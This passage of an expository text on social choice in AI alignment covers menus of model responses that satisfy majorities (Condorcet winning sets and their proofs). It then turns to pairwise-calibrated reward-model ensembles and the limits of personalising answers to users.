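Song and colleagues used a market model in which each voter faces personal prices for the candidates. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) gives a shorter proof of the same result without the market.

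For any lottery D over responses, a response's standing with a person is the probability that the person prefers it to a response drawn from D. We can picture each person's ranking as a strip of length 1, divided into segments that run from their least favourite response to their favourite. Each response's segment is as long as its probability in D, and its standing is the point where its segment begins. Drawing a response from D is the same as picking a point on the strip uniformly at random and taking the response whose segment contains it.

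The proof first shows that, for any threshold t between 0 and 1, there is a lottery D such that no response has a standing above t with more than a share 1 − t of people. Suppose we start from some lottery and move all its probability to the responses that have a standing above t with the most people. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's, implies that some lottery D already puts all its probability on such responses (with some care over standings exactly equal to t). For any one person, a response drawn from D has a standing above t with probability at most 1 − t, because the random point would have to land above t. So a response drawn from D has, on average, a standing above t with at most a share 1 − t of people. Since the responses in D all have the largest such share, no response can exceed 1 − t.

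Next, we draw k responses from D to make a menu. For any person, each draw lands above t with probability 1 − t. When it does, every response the person prefers to the drawn one has a segment that starts even higher, so its standing is above t. All k draws miss with probability at most t^k, so a random menu misses at most a share t^k of people on average. At least one menu does no worse than this average.

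Now consider any response outside that menu. If someone prefers it to the whole menu, either the menu misses that person or the response has a standing above t with them. The share of people who prefer it is therefore at most

1 − t + t^k

The best threshold is t = k^(−1/(k−1)), which makes the limit

1 − (k − 1) / k^(k/(k−1))

This is 0.528 for four responses and 0.465 for five, so five is the smallest number of responses for which the proof does not guarantee a majority. The right-hand column of the table comes from nested cycles like the one with 15 responses. Some populations come arbitrarily close to these shares, whichever menu the developer chooses.

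| Responses on the menu | Largest share that could prefer an outsider, according to the proof | Share that some populations approach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 40% |
| 5 | 46.5% | 33% |

It is still unknown whether three or four responses always suffice. Zilberstein, Martins and Berker (2026), in *MILP the Gap*, used a computer to search all possible populations for a counterexample, describing each population by the share of people who hold each ranking so that its size doesn't matter. They found that three responses always suffice when there are eight or fewer to choose from. A developer who collects rankings of eight responses to a prompt can therefore always find a suitable menu of three.

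Menus also work well where a single winner is least likely, with a limited panel and a practically endless supply of responses. In *Winning in the Limit*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) assume that every ranking is equally likely. For a large enough panel, as the number of responses grows, there is almost certainly a menu of k responses such that at most slightly more than 1/k of the panel prefers any given response outside the menu to those on it. For a menu of three, that is about a third.

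Choosing the menu at random gives a stronger guarantee, though only on average. Charikar and colleagues describe earlier work showing that, for some lottery over menus of k responses, the average share of people who prefer any given outsider to everything on the menu is less than 1/(k + 1). By the minimax theorem, we can suppose the developer knows how a rival will pick the outsider and can draw all k responses in the same way. The outsider is then one of k + 1 draws from the same lottery, so it is no more likely than any other draw to be a person's favourite. With one response on the menu, this lottery is the maximal lottery, and the limit is one half. With two, the limit falls to a third, although 67% of people may still prefer an outsider to the pair that is drawn.

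### What a menu leaves out

A Condorcet winning set satisfies majorities, so it needn't include anything for a minority. If 51 people prefer A and 49 prefer B, a set containing only A qualifies. A developer could instead require that no tenth of the population prefers the same omitted response to every response in the set. By the current bounds, 50 responses are always enough for this, but some populations need at least 19, which is more than most people would read for a question about a quarrel with a neighbour.

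The definition also assumes that people find the response they like best and ignore the rest. Song and colleagues study a stricter requirement, which counts a person as satisfied only if they prefer at least t responses on the menu to the outsider. With t = 2, their results imply that 19 responses are always enough to leave at most half the population dissatisfied, and that some populations need at least five.

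To check a menu, a developer must know how many people prefer each response outside it to every response on it. Pairwise comparisons don't show this directly, but they do give an upper limit. Only 20% of the hundred annotators prefer B to A, so at most 20% can prefer B to both A and C. When these limits are too loose, developers can ask people to rank several responses, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, or to choose between a menu and a response outside it.

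### Reward models that disagree as people do

A developer who wants to offer a range of answers can train a separate reward model for each group of annotators. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, object that annotators' recorded traits explain only part of their disagreement, and that annotators who match on all of those traits can still disagree sharply. They instead train a small ensemble of reward models without information about who the annotators are.

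The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward models that score y above z equals the share of people who prefer y to z. The models can have unequal weights. The error is the average of

(share of the ensemble that prefers y − share of people who prefer y)²

over prompts and pairs of responses. For the hundred annotators, four reward models can have an error of zero: one for each row of the table, with weights of 35%, 20%, 40% and 5%. Each model has an ordinary ranking, but together they reproduce the cycle, which no single reward model can do.

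We generally don't need one reward model per person. Suppose we could copy the preferences of k people drawn at random. If a share p of the population prefers y to z, the share in the sample has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, the average squared error is at most 0.01, so a typical error is at most about ten percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that a good ensemble of roughly this many reward models always exists, but that finding a perfect one is computationally intractable in general, even with a single prompt and exact data. In practice, they add one reward model at a time and train each to correct the remaining errors. The resulting ensembles matched people's disagreements more closely than is possible for a single reward model that must pick a definite winner in every pair. Such a model is easy to beat, since it in effect predicts that everyone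 agrees.

If the developer trains one policy on each reward model, the system can show the user every policy's answer, or merge the answers into one. It can also choose the policy that best fits what the user has said they want, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. With the four reward models above, picking at random gives A, B and C with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, the same as random dictatorship.

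But calibration doesn't guarantee those proportions. The other population of a hundred people, in which 35 put A first and 45 put C first, has the same pairwise results. An ensemble copied from that population would also be perfectly calibrated for this one, yet it would give C too often. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only for a mix that is consistent with the data.

An ensemble could also include a reward model with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the models that disagree most with the population without losing all of the calibration, but the guarantee is weak. If the typical error starts at 10 percentage points, it could rise to 35 after the developer removes every model whose rate of disagreement with people is more than 60 points above five times the best possible model's rate. Models that often disagree with the population also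 have unusual views, but not necessarily harmful ones.

### What adapting to the user can't solve

Giving people different answers works best when each person cares only about their own answer. If the answers also affect others, a policy that gives everyone their favourite may not have the highest average utility. In the example with X and Y, suppose that each person also loses c times the share of users who receive the answer that person dislikes. Half of the users receive it, so average utility under the adaptive policy is 1 − c/2. If a compromise answer is worth 0.6 to everyone and bothers nobody, giving it to all users is better when c exceeds 0.8.

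One reply is that a developer can set common rules for matters that affect other people, such as whether the model should help with a dangerous request, and adapt only its other answers to each user. This is sensible, and Halpern and colleagues also think people may share a standard on safety even when they disagree about much else. But someone must decide which matters need common rules, and people will disagree about that too. That decision needs a collective rule, which raises all the difficulties of choosing a single answer for everyone.

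The model also needs to know something relevant about the user. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, no policy that uses it can improve on the worst-case guarantee for a common lottery. Suppose the model tries to give C to the 40 annotators who put it first and A to the other 60, but misclassifies each person with probability e. With evenly spaced utilities, the average utility is 0.80 − 0.475e, so the policy beats always giving A as long as the model is wrong less than 42% of the time. Even then, when the model misclassifies one of the 35 people who rank the responses A, B, C, that person gets their last choice instead of the first choice they would get if it always gave A.

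GLHF offers some protection, because a developer can include everyone in one universal group and use its lottery when they know nothing else about a user. If GLHF is trained with no other groups, that lottery keeps the population-wide guarantee, but otherwise the guarantee covers only the average over all users. The simplest way to get missing information is to ask users for it. A menu does this without requiring them to describe themselves, and their choices can also guide what the model offers next time.

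Better information makes another problem worse, because a model that always gives people what they already prefer may expose them less to other views. Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation could reinforce biases and create echo chambers, and give this as one reason to keep ensembles small. With only a few policies, no answer can fit one person's opinions too closely. But a user who always picks the same policy from an ensemble of five will still see only one view. Showing several answers at once addresses the problem more directly, but users need more time to read them.

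None of the satisfaction measures used so far would detect this harm. Someone who likes A best is worse off by their own ranking whenever the model shows them C instead, even if reading C would have changed their mind. A developer who sometimes shows people views they don't prefer is therefore relying on a judgement about what is good for them, and has to defend the practice on those grounds.
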